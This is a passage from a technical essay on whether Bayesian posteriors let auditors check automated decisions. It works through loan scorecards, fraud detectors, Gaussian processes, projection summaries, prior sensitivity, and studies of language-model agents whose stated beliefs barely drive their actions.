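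The framework has three layers. In the governance layer, domain experts and legal authorities decide the network's variables, the dependencies between them, their prior probabilities, and who may change them. In the inference layer, the language model reads a file and proposes values for the variables. The network checks whether these values are consistent. If they aren't, the language model rereads the file. The network then computes the posterior, and a language model puts the result into ordinary language. The accountability layer keeps the full record for review and appeal.

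In the benefits scenario, the language model first reports with high confidence that the claimant is unemployed, but finds weak signs of a regular income. The network links employment to income, so it flags the conflict. The language model then gets a narrower request to examine the evidence on income, such as bank statements, employer references and freelance contracts. It finds no income, and the network computes a probability of 0.87 that the claimant is eligible. A claimant who disagrees can challenge the evidence for a single entry, such as the contribution record.

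An auditor can check this structure against the statute. If the statute required all four conditions, the probability of eligibility could not exceed that of the least certain condition, which is 0.83 for having no income. The example puts the probability of eligibility at 0.87, so either the network lets some claimants qualify without meeting every condition or its table of conditional probabilities is wrong. The figures are illustrative, but an auditor of a real system could raise the same objection using only the trace and the statute.

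The weak point is the step before the network, where a language model reads the file. Leonelli rules out treating the model's findings as certain, because every reading error would then pass straight into the network. They should instead enter as "virtual evidence", expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the condition is true than if it is false. Suppose the network starts with a probability of 0.75 that a claimant has no income, or odds of 3 to 1, and the language model reports finding none. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become 12 to 1 and the probability 0.92. With a ratio of 1.5, the odds become 4.5 to 1 and the probability 0.82. The file, the report and the network are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the ratio.

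Nobody yet knows how to derive that ratio from a language model's outputs. A language model scores possible next words, whereas the network needs the probability of a finding under each possible state of the claimant's affairs. Leonelli points out that even perfectly calibrated confidence scores would not supply these probabilities, and treats the mapping from outputs to probabilities as the mathematical core of the remaining research.

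Extraction errors can also be systematic. If the language model regularly misses the phrases that signal a condition, estimates based on its output can reverse the relationship and make the condition look more probable when the signal is absent. The network's structure would not reveal this, and requesting a second reading helps only if the error contradicts something else in the file. Leonelli also has no rule yet for when to stop requesting further readings, and no procedure for settling disagreements among the experts who draw the network. An office could learn the network from past decisions, but the network might then encode the office's habits instead of the statute.

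*ANCHOR* (2026), which combines factors generated by a language model with explicit Bayesian inference, similarly warns that biases or invented structures can pass from the language model into the Bayesian model. In designs like these, the posterior shows how the probability follows from the extracted facts. The language model extracts those facts from the file, and an auditor needs other tools to examine that step.

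### Rules and coefficients in finance

Lenders have heard a similar claim about models without a language model. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, describe models typically made of 10 to 30 short rules, such as one that lowers an applicant's score if their credit score is below 706. They contrast these models with LIME and SHAP because "the rules themselves constitute the explanation". Both are affiliated with Stratyfy, which sells such models.

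Each rule, such as "heavy debts imply default", has a weight ψ between 0 and 1. A rule adds ln(ψ/(1−ψ)) to an applicant's log-odds of default only if it applies to that applicant. A weight of 0.8 adds 1.39 and a weight of 0.5 adds nothing. With rules of this kind, the model is a logistic regression whose inputs are yes-or-no conditions, and an auditor can add up its score as easily as the invented lender's. But the model has no posterior over its weights. Gradient descent finds a single best value for each, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards 0.5.

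The demonstration departs further from the claim. Lesnik and Schäfer trained one boosted-tree model on Fannie Mae mortgages from 2006 and another on mortgages from 2010, then fitted 15 rules and an intercept to the difference between the two models' scores. The rules were informative. Borrowers with credit scores below 706 looked safer in 2010, when their default rate was 2.77%, down from 6.36% in 2006. But lenders had tightened their criteria after the financial crisis, and the 2006 model predicted a rate of only 2.4% for the 2010 group. The rule for low credit scores picked up the risk beyond that prediction. However, the rules are themselves a model fitted to the outputs of two black boxes, so they explain a decision only post hoc. A lender that scored applicants with the 2006 trees plus the rules could interpret the rules' correction but not the trees' score.

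In *Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance*, Al Mamun, Devnath and colleagues (2025) use a Bayesian logistic regression to detect fraud. Their design flags a transaction when its predictive probability exceeds a threshold, so the posterior produces the flag. In their review of earlier work, they write that the interpretable effects of such models support "policy audits". Their own data illustrate this poorly, because the dataset protects cardholders by replacing 28 of the 30 inputs with anonymous mixtures of the original variables. An auditor could see the effect of each mixture without knowing what it measured.

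None of these three works tested the claim with auditors. Leonelli had not built the system, Lesnik and Schäfer report no trial with users, and Al Mamun and colleagues measured predictive performance and computing time.

The closest thing to a trial comes from an older paper, *Bayesian probabilistic models for corporate context* (Toraldo and Priuli, 2021), which describes a Bayesian network at Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. The internal audit department used it to check the performance evaluations of its own auditors for bias. The network learned from the records of 234 auditors to predict a person's overall evaluation on a scale from 1 to 10. When experts doubted a prediction, they looked at the full distribution. In two such cases the predicted evaluation was 5. The network gave 5 a probability of 62% in the first case but only 36% in the second, where 4, 5 and 6 together had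 96%. The experts could see from the distributions, but not from the single number, that the first prediction deserved more trust.

However, people made the decision, not the network. They evaluated the auditors and could compare their judgement with the network's prediction, which was exactly right in 12 of 35 test cases. Toraldo and Priuli did not test the distributions against SHAP or LIME. They suggest both as options for networks with continuous inputs, where their own measure of influence is harder to compute.

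*SHARC* (2026), a paper on bank capital requirements, also applies KernelSHAP to a Bayesian model. The model is a Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution over whole functions and so has no short list of coefficients to read. The output comes from the posterior, but the analyst still uses SHAP to divide it among the inputs.

### Point estimates and approximations

Even a conventional Bayesian model may not use the posterior that its documentation describes. Averaging over thousands of posterior draws takes time, so a lender may score applicants with one value per coefficient, such as the posterior mean. For the refused applicant, this changes the estimated probability of default by only about 0.002, but it matters more when data are scarce.

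Suppose a new lender has so few past loans that the posterior for one applicant's log-odds of default has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The probability of default is 0.18 at the mean but 0.22 when averaged over the posterior, because the logistic curve rises more steeply above this point than it falls below it. With a cut-off of 0.20, software that uses the posterior means approves the loan, but an auditor who works from the full posterior wrongly expects a refusal, even though the posterior is correct.

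The posterior may be an approximation. Sampling methods, such as the one Guan and Jiao used for the German credit data, get closer to the exact posterior with more draws. Variational inference picks the closest match from a family of simpler distributions, which is usually faster. Al Mamun and colleagues needed 312 seconds for 1,000 draws by sampling on an ordinary processor, 6.2 seconds on a graphics processor and 3.8 seconds with a variational method.

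Mean-field approximation, a common variational method, treats all parameters as independent, which tends to make credible intervals too narrow. If the exact posterior in the loan example had a correlation of −0.8 between the coefficients for debt and missed payments, a mean-field approximation would shrink the standard deviation of each to 60% of its true value. The 95% interval for the contribution of missed payments would run from 0.94 to 1.46 instead of from 0.76 to 1.64.

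If the deployed software uses an approximate posterior, then that approximation produced the decision, and the auditor should read it however crude it is. The auditor reads the wrong distribution when the file contains one and the software uses another, for example if the validation team runs a long sampling procedure for its report and the engineers deploy a faster approximation. An auditor should therefore ask for the parameter values that the scoring software loads, and will need separate proof that the software loaded them.

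### A posterior that the model reports without using

The gap can be wider when one language model writes both the posterior and the decision. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, by Cui and Lin, measures that gap. The study uses recorded dialogues in which two people on an imaginary camping trip divide packages of food, water and firewood. Each person privately ranks the three goods in one of six possible orders. A negotiator who infers the other person's ranking can propose a better deal.

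Cui and Lin built two negotiators. In the first, the "teacher", a language model scores how well the dialogue so far fits each of the six rankings, and Bayes' rule turns the scores into a posterior. A planner then lists every possible division of the packages and values each one by the agent's own points plus the opponent's expected points under the posterior. What the teacher has inferred about the opponent's ranking reaches the planner only through the posterior. The second, the "student", is a single language model with 8 billion parameters that learned from the teacher's output to write the six probabilities, the type of move, the terms of any offer, and the message, in that order.

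The student's stated posteriors were informative on 1,054 turns from 150 new dialogues. Their Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the truth) was 0.114. The teacher scored 0.085, and giving every ranking a probability of one-sixth would have scored 0.139. An auditor who checked only the posterior's accuracy would have found little wrong.

Cui and Lin then replaced the stated posterior before the student wrote the rest of its answer. The move or offer changed on 1.5% of turns when they substituted complete certainty in the correct ranking, and on 1.8% when they substituted certainty in the ranking farthest from the truth. Correcting the posterior did not reliably help. On turns where the correction changed something, agreement with the human negotiator improved in 5 cases and worsened in 11.

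The task accounts for part of this, because most turns are conversation and only 181 involved a formal decision, a concrete offer or an offer awaiting an answer. But the false posterior changed only about 19 turns (1.8% of 1,054). Even if all of them were among those 181, that is only about a tenth. The posterior may also matter little for accepting offers in this game, since a planner that gave all six rankings equal probability matched human acceptances slightly better than the teacher did (F1 of 0.926 against 0.897).

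Cui and Lin also ran the planner on the student's stated posterior for the 181 turns and compared its recommendation with what the student did. The two agreed on 76 turns, or 42%. On 67 of the remaining 105, the student's leading hypothesis was the correct ranking, so a mistaken belief about the opponent's ranking doesn't explain those mismatches. This comparison assumes that the planner values deals correctly, and the student may not have learned to value them that way. The replacement test doesn't need this assumption, and its result supports the same conclusion.

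Cui and Lin conclude that the student learned to produce the posterior and the action through parallel pathways. A version trained without the probabilities predicted acceptances about as well (0.921 against 0.908). The student's posterior therefore gives an auditor a fairly accurate forecast of the opponent's ranking but little information about why the student accepted or refused.

When Cui and Lin made the teacher score only the newest remark and accumulate the evidence with Bayes' rule, its posteriors were worse than equal probabilities at every setting they tried. It worked only when the language model scored the whole dialogue at once. The language model therefore weighs the evidence over time internally, and the auditor can follow the teacher's reasoning only from the scores onwards.

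*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in another language model, gpt-oss-20b. The study covered 3,194 decisions in a task where the model had to cross a small grid, collect a key and pass through a locked door. Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its preferences from its choices, then calculated how much expected value it lost by acting against those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The estimates of its position became less precise during the reasoning, so more precise beliefs about position do not explain the smaller loss. In three failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked and still chose it.

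Training can narrow the gap. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a language model that recommended flights to users with hidden preferences. One had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other from the users' true choices. The first matched the Bayesian assistant in 84% of cases and the second in 69%. When Tsvilodub and colleagues injected a belief about the user's preferences into the models' activations, only the first version followed it, and only in part. Researchers find these beliefs by applying statistical probes to the activations, so an auditor would need access to the model's internals to repeat the test.

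Cui and Lin suggest a simpler remedy of passing their student's stated posterior to an explicit planner before the student writes the action. The posterior would then shape the decision by construction, as it does in the teacher.

### A posterior on top of an opaque representation

A posterior can produce a decision without covering most of the reasoning behind it. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, looked for fake user profiles that manipulate recommendations on film and shopping sites. A neural network first converted each profile into 64 numbers, called an embedding. A Bayesian layer then learned a mean-field posterior over the weights, one for each number. This layer amounts to a Bayesian logistic regression, as Swarup and colleagues note, so its posterior is the same kind as the lender's. But the 64 numbers, unlike the lender's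 inputs such as missed payments, have no names to tell an auditor what each weight refers to.

Detection was almost perfect on easy fakes, but the AUROC fell to 0.494 on the hardest ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine profile, so 0.5 is chance. The calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, rose from 0.006 to 0.374. A simple check on the raw data, with no embedding and nothing to tune, scored 0.92 to 0.97 on the hard cases in three datasets. This check would still raise many false alarms, but it shows that the raw data contained a strong signal, which the neural network had discarded.

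Swarup and colleagues prove that no refinement of the Bayesian layer can recover a signal that the embedding has lost. If the embedding φ(x) of a profile x has the same distribution for fake and genuine profiles, so does any score D(φ(x)) calculated from it. A random fake is then as likely to score above a random genuine profile as below it, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This is true whether or not D is Bayesian, and better calibration doesn't help. The hardest fakes met the condition only approximately, which is why some measured AUROCs differ slightly from 0.5.

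The posterior did not clearly indicate the failure. One version of the layer learned a confidence parameter, which an auditor might expect to fall as the cases became harder. It averaged 0.39 and 0.33 on the two easiest sets of fakes, 0.69 on a harder set that the layer could still detect, and 0.55 where detection failed. An auditor who read higher values as better detection would have trusted the layer more on the cases it missed than on the easy ones.

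These data concern recommendations, not payments. The near-chance result came from a film-rating dataset, while the AUROC on hard cases in two other datasets was 0.81 and 0.85. But the proof applies to any decision system that feeds an embedding into a Bayesian model. If a neural network converts each applicant's bank statements into 64 numbers for the lender's model, two applicants with the same 64 numbers get the same probability of default, even if their statements differ.

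For such a system, SHAP has an advantage over the posterior because an auditor can apply it to the neural network and the Bayesian layer together, from the raw fields to the final score. Despite doubts about SHAP's faithfulness, an exact calculation of its marginal version assigns zero to any field that the network ignores. An auditor cannot learn from the posterior over the 64 weights that a field was ignored, because that field never reaches the Bayesian layer.

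### When the premise holds

The premise holds if the deployed software calculates the decision from the parameter distribution on file and inputs that the auditor can trace to the case record, and if nothing in the record can affect the decision any other way. The loan model meets these conditions as long as the lender doesn't also apply a blacklist or similar rule. Glassbox would meet them only from the extracted facts onwards, and the fraud detector only from the embedding onwards. The negotiation student does not meet them, because the dialogue can affect its moves without passing through the posterior.

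An auditor with access to the software can test the condition as Cui and Lin did, by changing the posterior and running the case again. The score is more informative than the decision. If the auditor sets the coefficient for missed payments to zero, the refused applicant's log-odds should fall from 0.40 to −0.80 and the probability of default from 0.60 to 0.31. The lender would still refuse the loan, since 0.31 is above the cut-off of 0.20, so an auditor who checked only the decision could wrongly conclude that the posterior had no effect. If the new probability is not 0.31, the software is not calculating it from the posterior on file in the way the lender describes.

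## Can an auditor read the parameters?

An auditor has to find the coefficient for missed payments before setting it to zero. In the loan model, the auditor only has to read a label. Many Bayesian models have no such coefficient, even if the software calculates every decision from the posterior exactly as the lender describes.

### From four coefficients to thousands of weights

The table below lists six kinds of Bayesian model, starting with the easiest to read.

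| Model | What one posterior draw contains | What an auditor can read in it |
|---|---|---|
| Short logistic scorecard | A few coefficients | The direction and size of each input's effect |
| Hierarchical model | Coefficients for each branch or region, and the spread between them | The same effects for each group, if the auditor allows for pooling |
| Additive model | Weights for the pieces of several curves | The curves, once someone plots them |
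| Bayesian trees | Many small decision trees whose outputs are summed | Very little in any single tree |
| Gaussian process | A whole function | Predictions, but no coefficients |
| Bayesian neural network | Often thousands of weights | Almost nothing in any single weight |

The order is only rough. A scorecard with 200 overlapping inputs can be harder to follow than an additive model with three curves.

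The entries in a hierarchical model depend on one another, so an auditor can misread them by treating the model as a longer scorecard. Suppose the lender has 40 branches, and the model gives each its own adjustment to the log-odds. The model estimates that these adjustments vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. One branch has made few loans, and its own records alone give an adjustment of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.40. The model gives those records a weight of 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36, which reduces the adjustment to 0.29. An auditor who sees only the 0.29 might conclude that the branch's record is slightly worse than average, when it is actually much worse and the model shrank the adjustment because the branch has made few loans.

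Bayesian tree models are hard to read partly because they contain so many trees. A model that adds up 200 trees and has 1,000 posterior draws contains 200,000 trees, and different sets of trees can produce nearly the same predictions. A Gaussian process has only a few parameters, but they control how smooth the function is. An auditor might learn from them that risk can change quickly with debt, but not whether it rises or falls.

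In a Bayesian neural network, even a perfect summary of each weight can be useless. Suppose a network has ten hidden units, which compute intermediate values, and every weight has the same zero-centred normal prior. Swapping two units together with their weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so there are 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements, all equally probable in the exact posterior. For one common type of unit (tanh), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of the unit also changes no predictions. The exact posterior mean of each of these weights is therefore zero, however well the network predicts, and the four-line summary that works for the loan model would show only zeros. In practice, sampling algorithms usually explore only some of the arrangements, so the printed means would differ from zero, but only because of which arrangements the run happened to explore.

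### Two inputs that measure the same thing

Even a short scorecard can mislead someone who reads it one line at a time. Suppose the lender buys a payment-history score from each of two credit bureaus and enters both in standard units, with higher scores for worse histories. The scores are nearly duplicates, so the past loans show that payment history matters but not which bureau's score should get the weight. In the posterior, each coefficient has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and the correlation between them is −0.98, so if one is larger, the other is almost certainly smaller.

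Each coefficient's 95% interval runs from −0.89 to 1.89. An auditor in the habit of dismissing inputs whose interval includes zero would dismiss both. But the variance of their sum is

0.71² + 0.71² − 2 × 0.98 × 0.71² = 0.020

The sum therefore has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.14, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.28. For an applicant one unit above average on both scores, payment history adds 1.0 to the log-odds. If the rest of the model puts the applicant's log-odds at −2.0, payment history raises the probability of default from 0.12 to 0.27, past the cut-off of 0.20, and the applicant is refused. The same applicant would be approved if both "insignificant" inputs were removed.

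The wide intervals are still correct, because they apply to applicants whose two scores disagree, and the lender has seen few such people. Someone one unit above average at the first bureau and average at the second gets a contribution of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the prediction for that person is uncertain. SHAP would not prevent the misreading. For the applicant with two high scores, marginal SHAP assigns 0.5 to each score, and computing it for every posterior draw gives the same two wide intervals.

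Comparing intervals can also mislead. In the original loan example, the interval for the contribution of debt (0.61 to 1.19) overlaps the one for missed payments (0.76 to 1.64), so an auditor might think their order is unsettled. The difference between the contributions has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so the probability that missed payments counted for more is about 87%.

The auditor can fix this by asking for the posterior draws as well as the summary, then adding the two coefficients in each draw and taking the interval of the sums. A table of correlations helps less. The 25 parameters of the German credit model form 300 pairs, and three inputs can be redundant together even if no two of them are near-duplicates. Even with the draws, the auditor needs some understanding of what the inputs measure to know which sum to calculate.

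### SHAP on top of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process has no coefficients to add. Ujjwala Vadrevu's *SHARC* (July 2026) presents this as a barrier to using such models to set bank capital. Banks hold capital against trading losses, and one measure of how much they need is stressed value-at-risk, a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed under crisis conditions. Vadrevu argues that supervisors can't trace this figure through a Gaussian process as they can through older models with fully specified formulas, and proposes attaching SHAP to the Gaussian process to solve this.

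However, SHAP is used here to explain only the calculation that follows the Gaussian process. For each of seven share indexes, a Gaussian process predicts a mean return and a standard deviation. A further calculation turns these 14 numbers into the capital measure, and SHAP divides the result among them. A supervisor can see how much the predicted fall in European shares adds to the capital measure, but not how the Gaussian process produced that prediction.

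Vadrevu mainly checks whether the indexes with the deepest assumed losses make the largest contributions. In a scenario of war in West Asia, Hong Kong's Hang Seng index loses 45% and the EURO STOXX 50 loses 40%, yet the European index's predicted mean return contributes most. The portfolio's weights might explain this, but the result does not meet the check. *SHARC* also reports no trial with supervisors, so it doesn't show that they find the posterior unreadable or the SHAP charts readable.

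### Projecting the posterior onto a simpler model

In another approach, Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2020), in *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization*, first fit the most accurate model they can, without regard to readability. They then choose a simpler type of function, such as a straight line or a sum of curves, and a set of cases on which to compare the two. For each posterior draw, they find the simple function that comes closest to the draw's predictions on those cases. This step is called projection, and the resulting functions form the "projected posterior".

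If the lender replaces its logistic equation with a Gaussian process for the log-odds, an auditor can summarize the effect of debt with a straight line. A simple example has three borrowers who differ only in debt-to-income, with values of −1, 0 and 1. In one posterior draw their log-odds are −2.0, −1.5 and 0.4, and the closest straight line has a slope of 1.2. In another draw they are −2.2, −1.4 and −0.2, and the slope is 1.0. A thousand draws give a thousand slopes, and the range of the middle 95% is a 95% credible interval for the average effect of debt.

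The last step is to report how much the simplification loses. Woody and colleagues use

R² = 1 − Σ [f(xᵢ) − γ(xᵢ)]² / Σ [f(xᵢ) − f̄]²

where f is the full model, γ is the summary and f̄ is the full model's average prediction. A value of 1 means that the summary reproduces every prediction. The two lines above have values of 0.90 and 0.99, since the first draw bends more. A second measure gives the approximate percentage by which prediction intervals widen if the summary replaces the full model.

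If the loss is too large, the analyst fits a small decision tree to the differences between the model's predictions and the summary's, looks for a pattern, and makes the summary more flexible. Woody and colleagues applied this to a Gaussian process that predicts house values in California from income, population, number of rooms, longitude and latitude. A linear summary captured 66% of the variation in the model's predictions, and a sum of curves captured 76%. The decision tree pointed to location, and letting longitude and latitude act jointly raised this to 81%. They stopped there because the next worthwhile improvement, a joint effect of location and income, would have been much harder to read.

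They also tested the search on simulated data with a known interaction between two of six correlated inputs. A sum of curves kept only 61% of the variation, and adding the correct interaction raised this to about 96%. In repeated simulations, the correct pair gave the largest improvement 98.9% of the time. The search can therefore reveal interactions that a list of SHAP values can conceal.

Projection also helps when inputs are near-duplicates. Woody and colleagues summarised a linear model of crime in which two of the 15 predictors were police spending in consecutive years. In the full model, the posterior for each of these two coefficients had one peak near zero and another away from it. When the summary dropped one of the two predictors, the remaining coefficient lost its peak near zero because it now captured the effect of both. A six-predictor summary kept about 95% of the variation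 in the model's predictions.

An analyst could instead pick the six best predictors and fit a new model to the same data. Woody and colleagues call this "posterior hacking", since the analyst uses the data once to choose the predictors and again to estimate their effects. The refitted intervals were narrower than the projected ones because they did not include the uncertainty about which predictors belong in the model.

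The method also works for models that estimate a distribution or sort cases into groups. In *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models*, Bolfarine, Lopes and Carvalho (2025) fitted a flexible model to the velocities of 82 galaxies. The model describes the distribution well but tends to produce too many groups. They projected it onto mixtures of three and four bell curves, each with credible bands. A lender that sorts its customers into segments could do the same, but an auditor should remember that the number of segments depends partly on the analyst's choice of summary.

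### How the summary differs from LIME

A projected posterior is a post-hoc explanation, because a separate procedure produces it from a finished model. Woody and colleagues describe the second stage as a "post hoc investigation" that uses surrogates. A bank that gives its auditor such a summary therefore still relies on post-hoc explanation, though perhaps a better kind.

A projected slope improves on BayesLIME mainly in its treatment of uncertainty. A BayesLIME interval describes one finished model, whereas a projected slope's interval reflects the lender's limited data, because each posterior draw is a different function that is plausible given the data. Taking more draws only makes the estimates of the interval's ends more precise. An auditor cannot get this kind of interval from a single fitted black box.

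The other differences between projection and LIME are smaller. For their local summaries of the California model, Woody and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial census tracts in each area and ran the model on them, much as LIME runs a model on altered copies of a case. They still contrast their method with LIME's repeated queries, because they evaluate the model only at chosen cases. Their results also depended on how they drew each area's boundaries. The linear summary fitted Fresno well, Greater Los Angeles poorly, and Los Angeles County alone even worse. Ribeiro and colleagues had already recommended reporting the loss of fit for LIME, so that practice is not unique to projection.

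An average loss of fit can hide a large error for one person. Suppose the full model gives an applicant log-odds of −1.2 and the summary gives −1.6. The lender's cut-off is −1.39, so the model refuses the loan and the summary implies approval. An R² of 0.95 across all applicants would not rule this out. When an auditor uses a summary to examine a particular refusal, the file should include the gap between the model and the summary for that applicant.

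### Where a preference for simple models belongs

A lender could avoid the gap by making the model itself simple. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019) argue against doing this through a prior that favours few inputs or short rules. They say a prior should express what the modeller believes about the process behind the data, whereas readability concerns what users want. They instead put that preference in a utility function, which scores the possible choices by how well they serve the user.

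Suppose the lender in the loan example wants a shorter table and chooses a prior that fixes the coefficient for credit history at zero. The contribution of the applicant's short history, which had an interval from 0.06 to 0.54, becomes exactly zero with no uncertainty. If the other coefficients stayed the same, the log-odds would fall from 0.40 to 0.10. An auditor would read the zero as a finding from the loan data, although the lender set it to shorten the table.

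Afrabandpey and colleagues instead fit an accurate reference model first and then choose the readable model whose parameters η minimise

∫ πₓ(z) KL[ p(y | z, θ, M) ‖ p(y | z, η, T) ] dz + Ω(η)

Here M is the reference model with parameters θ, T is the readable type of model, and πₓ(z) gives more weight to cases z near the case x being explained. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the readable model's predictive distribution is from the reference model's. If the reference model gives a 0.60 probability of default, a readable model that gives 0.50 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that gives 0.20 has a divergence of 0.38. Ω(η) penalizes complexity, for example by adding a fixed amount for each end point of a decision tree. An extra branch is worthwhile only if it reduces the average divergence by more than the penalty it adds.

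In experiments on seven datasets, decision trees fitted to a Bayesian tree model predicted better than trees of the same size fitted directly to the data, except when the trees were so small that both did badly. The Bayesian model had already smoothed out much of the noise in the data. The evidence that the trees fitted to it were also more stable was weaker, with a clear difference on only one dataset.

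The method can also show a neural network's uncertainty. Afrabandpey and colleagues took an approximately Bayesian network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s and fitted a separate logistic regression to each of several posterior draws. Early in training, the regressions differed on whether the upper loop of a digit indicated a 3 or an 8. After training, the effect had the same direction in each regression and varied mainly in strength, a change that a table of the network's weights would not have shown.

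The argument about priors is convincing as statistics, but if the lender keeps using the reference model for its decisions, the auditor reads a different model from the one used to make them. A model simplified through its prior may predict less well and may misstate what the data support, but it is at least the model the lender used to refuse the loan. The lender can avoid this trade-off by making decisions with the readable model, which Afrabandpey and colleagues' method also allows, and can measure how much accuracy this loses relative to the reference model. A preference for simplicity does belong in the prior if the modeller really believes that the underlying process is simple, as Afrabandpey and colleagues accept.

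### What people do with visible coefficients

All of this assumes that people make good use of parameters they can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that had either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the model's prediction, but only some participants in each group also saw its coefficients. The two models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

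People who saw a two-input model with its coefficients were best at predicting the model's output. They did not follow the model more closely when it was right, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. Showing people all eight coefficients did not help them predict the output, and in the first two experiments the people who saw all eight made the largest errors in predicting it.

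The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. More worryingly, in the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. The same happened in the second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment.

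These participants were pricing one apartment after another, which is closer to a loan officer's work than an auditor's. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues informally audited the model when they designed the test. They looked at the coefficients, saw that the model valued bathrooms too highly, and invented an apartment that would expose the fault. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Visible coefficients therefore helped experts looking for a weakness in the model but hindered members of the public judging a single case. An auditor does both, and for individual cases it seems sensible to form a view of the file before looking at the coefficients.

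Professional experience may not be enough to prevent such errors. In the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, where explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, professional analysts had about the same odds of a correct decision as other participants (odds ratio 0.94, standard error 0.17). Accuracy fell sharply when the model's score was badly wrong. But these analysts saw Shapley values, not a model's parameters.

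Research on auditors has mostly been about whether they trust an algorithm. Ulla and Commerford, in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, studied whether auditors' reliance depends on the uncertainty of an estimate and on the algorithm's ability to adapt. In one of the two experiments, experienced auditors assessed a patent valuation, according to Gies Business (2025), the University of Illinois's business school. *Challenges for Leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Audit Procedures* (Gu, Duan and Vasarhelyi, 2025) discusses auditors' attitudes and the difficulty of verifying an explanation. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority came closer to testing error detection, but with consumers. Its *Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an online experiment on whether different kinds of explanation help people judge if a credit decision is wrong.

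None of these studies gave auditors a posterior and measured what they concluded from it. Participants in the apartment experiments saw coefficients without credible intervals, so the results don't show whether intervals would have made people more cautious or just been misread as well. Researchers could test this directly by giving model validators the scorecard with the two credit bureaus. Some validators would get only the table of separate intervals, and others would also get the posterior draws. The researchers would then count how many in each group dismiss payment history.

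## What the posterior takes for granted: prior, model form and data

A validator who reads every posterior draw correctly still learns only what follows from the lender's prior, equation and loan records. The usual notation makes this dependence visible:

p(θ | y, M) ∝ p(y | θ, M) × p(θ | M)

Here θ stands for the parameters, y for the data and M for the model, including its prior. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Everything to the right of a vertical bar is taken as given, so the posterior on the left describes uncertainty about θ but not about y or M. For the refused applicant, the interval from 0.45 to 0.73 covers uncertainty about four coefficients, but not the possibility that the prior is badly chosen, an input is missing or the set of past loans is unrepresentative.

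The posterior is therefore incomplete by definition, which counts against the third premise. How much this matters depends on whether the assumptions change decisions and whether an auditor can tell whether they do.

### One supplier, two priors

Suppose a company flags any supplier whose next delivery has a predictive probability of failure above 0.15. One supplier has failed on 3 of its 10 deliveries. A common prior for a failure rate is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which works like an earlier record of *a* failures and *b* successes. After *f* failures in *n* deliveries, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *f*, *b* + *n* − *f*). Its mean, (*a* + *f*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), is also the predictive probability that the next delivery fails.

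Two analysts both expect a failure rate of 10% before they see the record, but they choose different priors.

| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior | Posterior mean | Probability that the failure rate exceeds 0.15 | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | Beta(4, 16) | 0.20 | 68% | Yes |
| Beta(10, 90) | 0.10 | Beta(13, 97) | 0.118 | 15% | No |

The priors differ only in strength. Beta(1, 9) carries the weight of 10 deliveries and Beta(10, 90) the weight of 100. The stronger prior gives a 95% interval of about 0.065 to 0.18, compared with 0.06 to 0.40 under the weaker one. An auditor who takes a narrow interval as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the stronger prior. But most of that precision comes from the prior rather than from this supplier's deliveries. It is justified only if the company has evidence about comparable suppliers that is as informative as 100 deliveries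 from this one.

To run a prior sensitivity check, an auditor lists the priors that a reasonable analyst could have chosen, ideally before seeing their effect on the decision. The auditor then recalculates the posterior under each one and records which decisions change. If the prior mean stays at 0.10 and the prior is worth s deliveries, the posterior mean is (0.1s + 3)/(s + 10), which equals 0.15 when s is 30. The dispute is then about whether the company's earlier knowledge is worth more than 30 deliveries, and the auditor can ask for the records that support it, as some regulators do. The auditor should also vary the prior mean. If the prior is worth 100 deliveries, the company would flag this supplier only if the prior mean were above 0.135.

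More data reduce the problem. With 30 failures in 100 deliveries, the two posterior means would be 0.28 and 0.20, and the company would flag the supplier under either prior.

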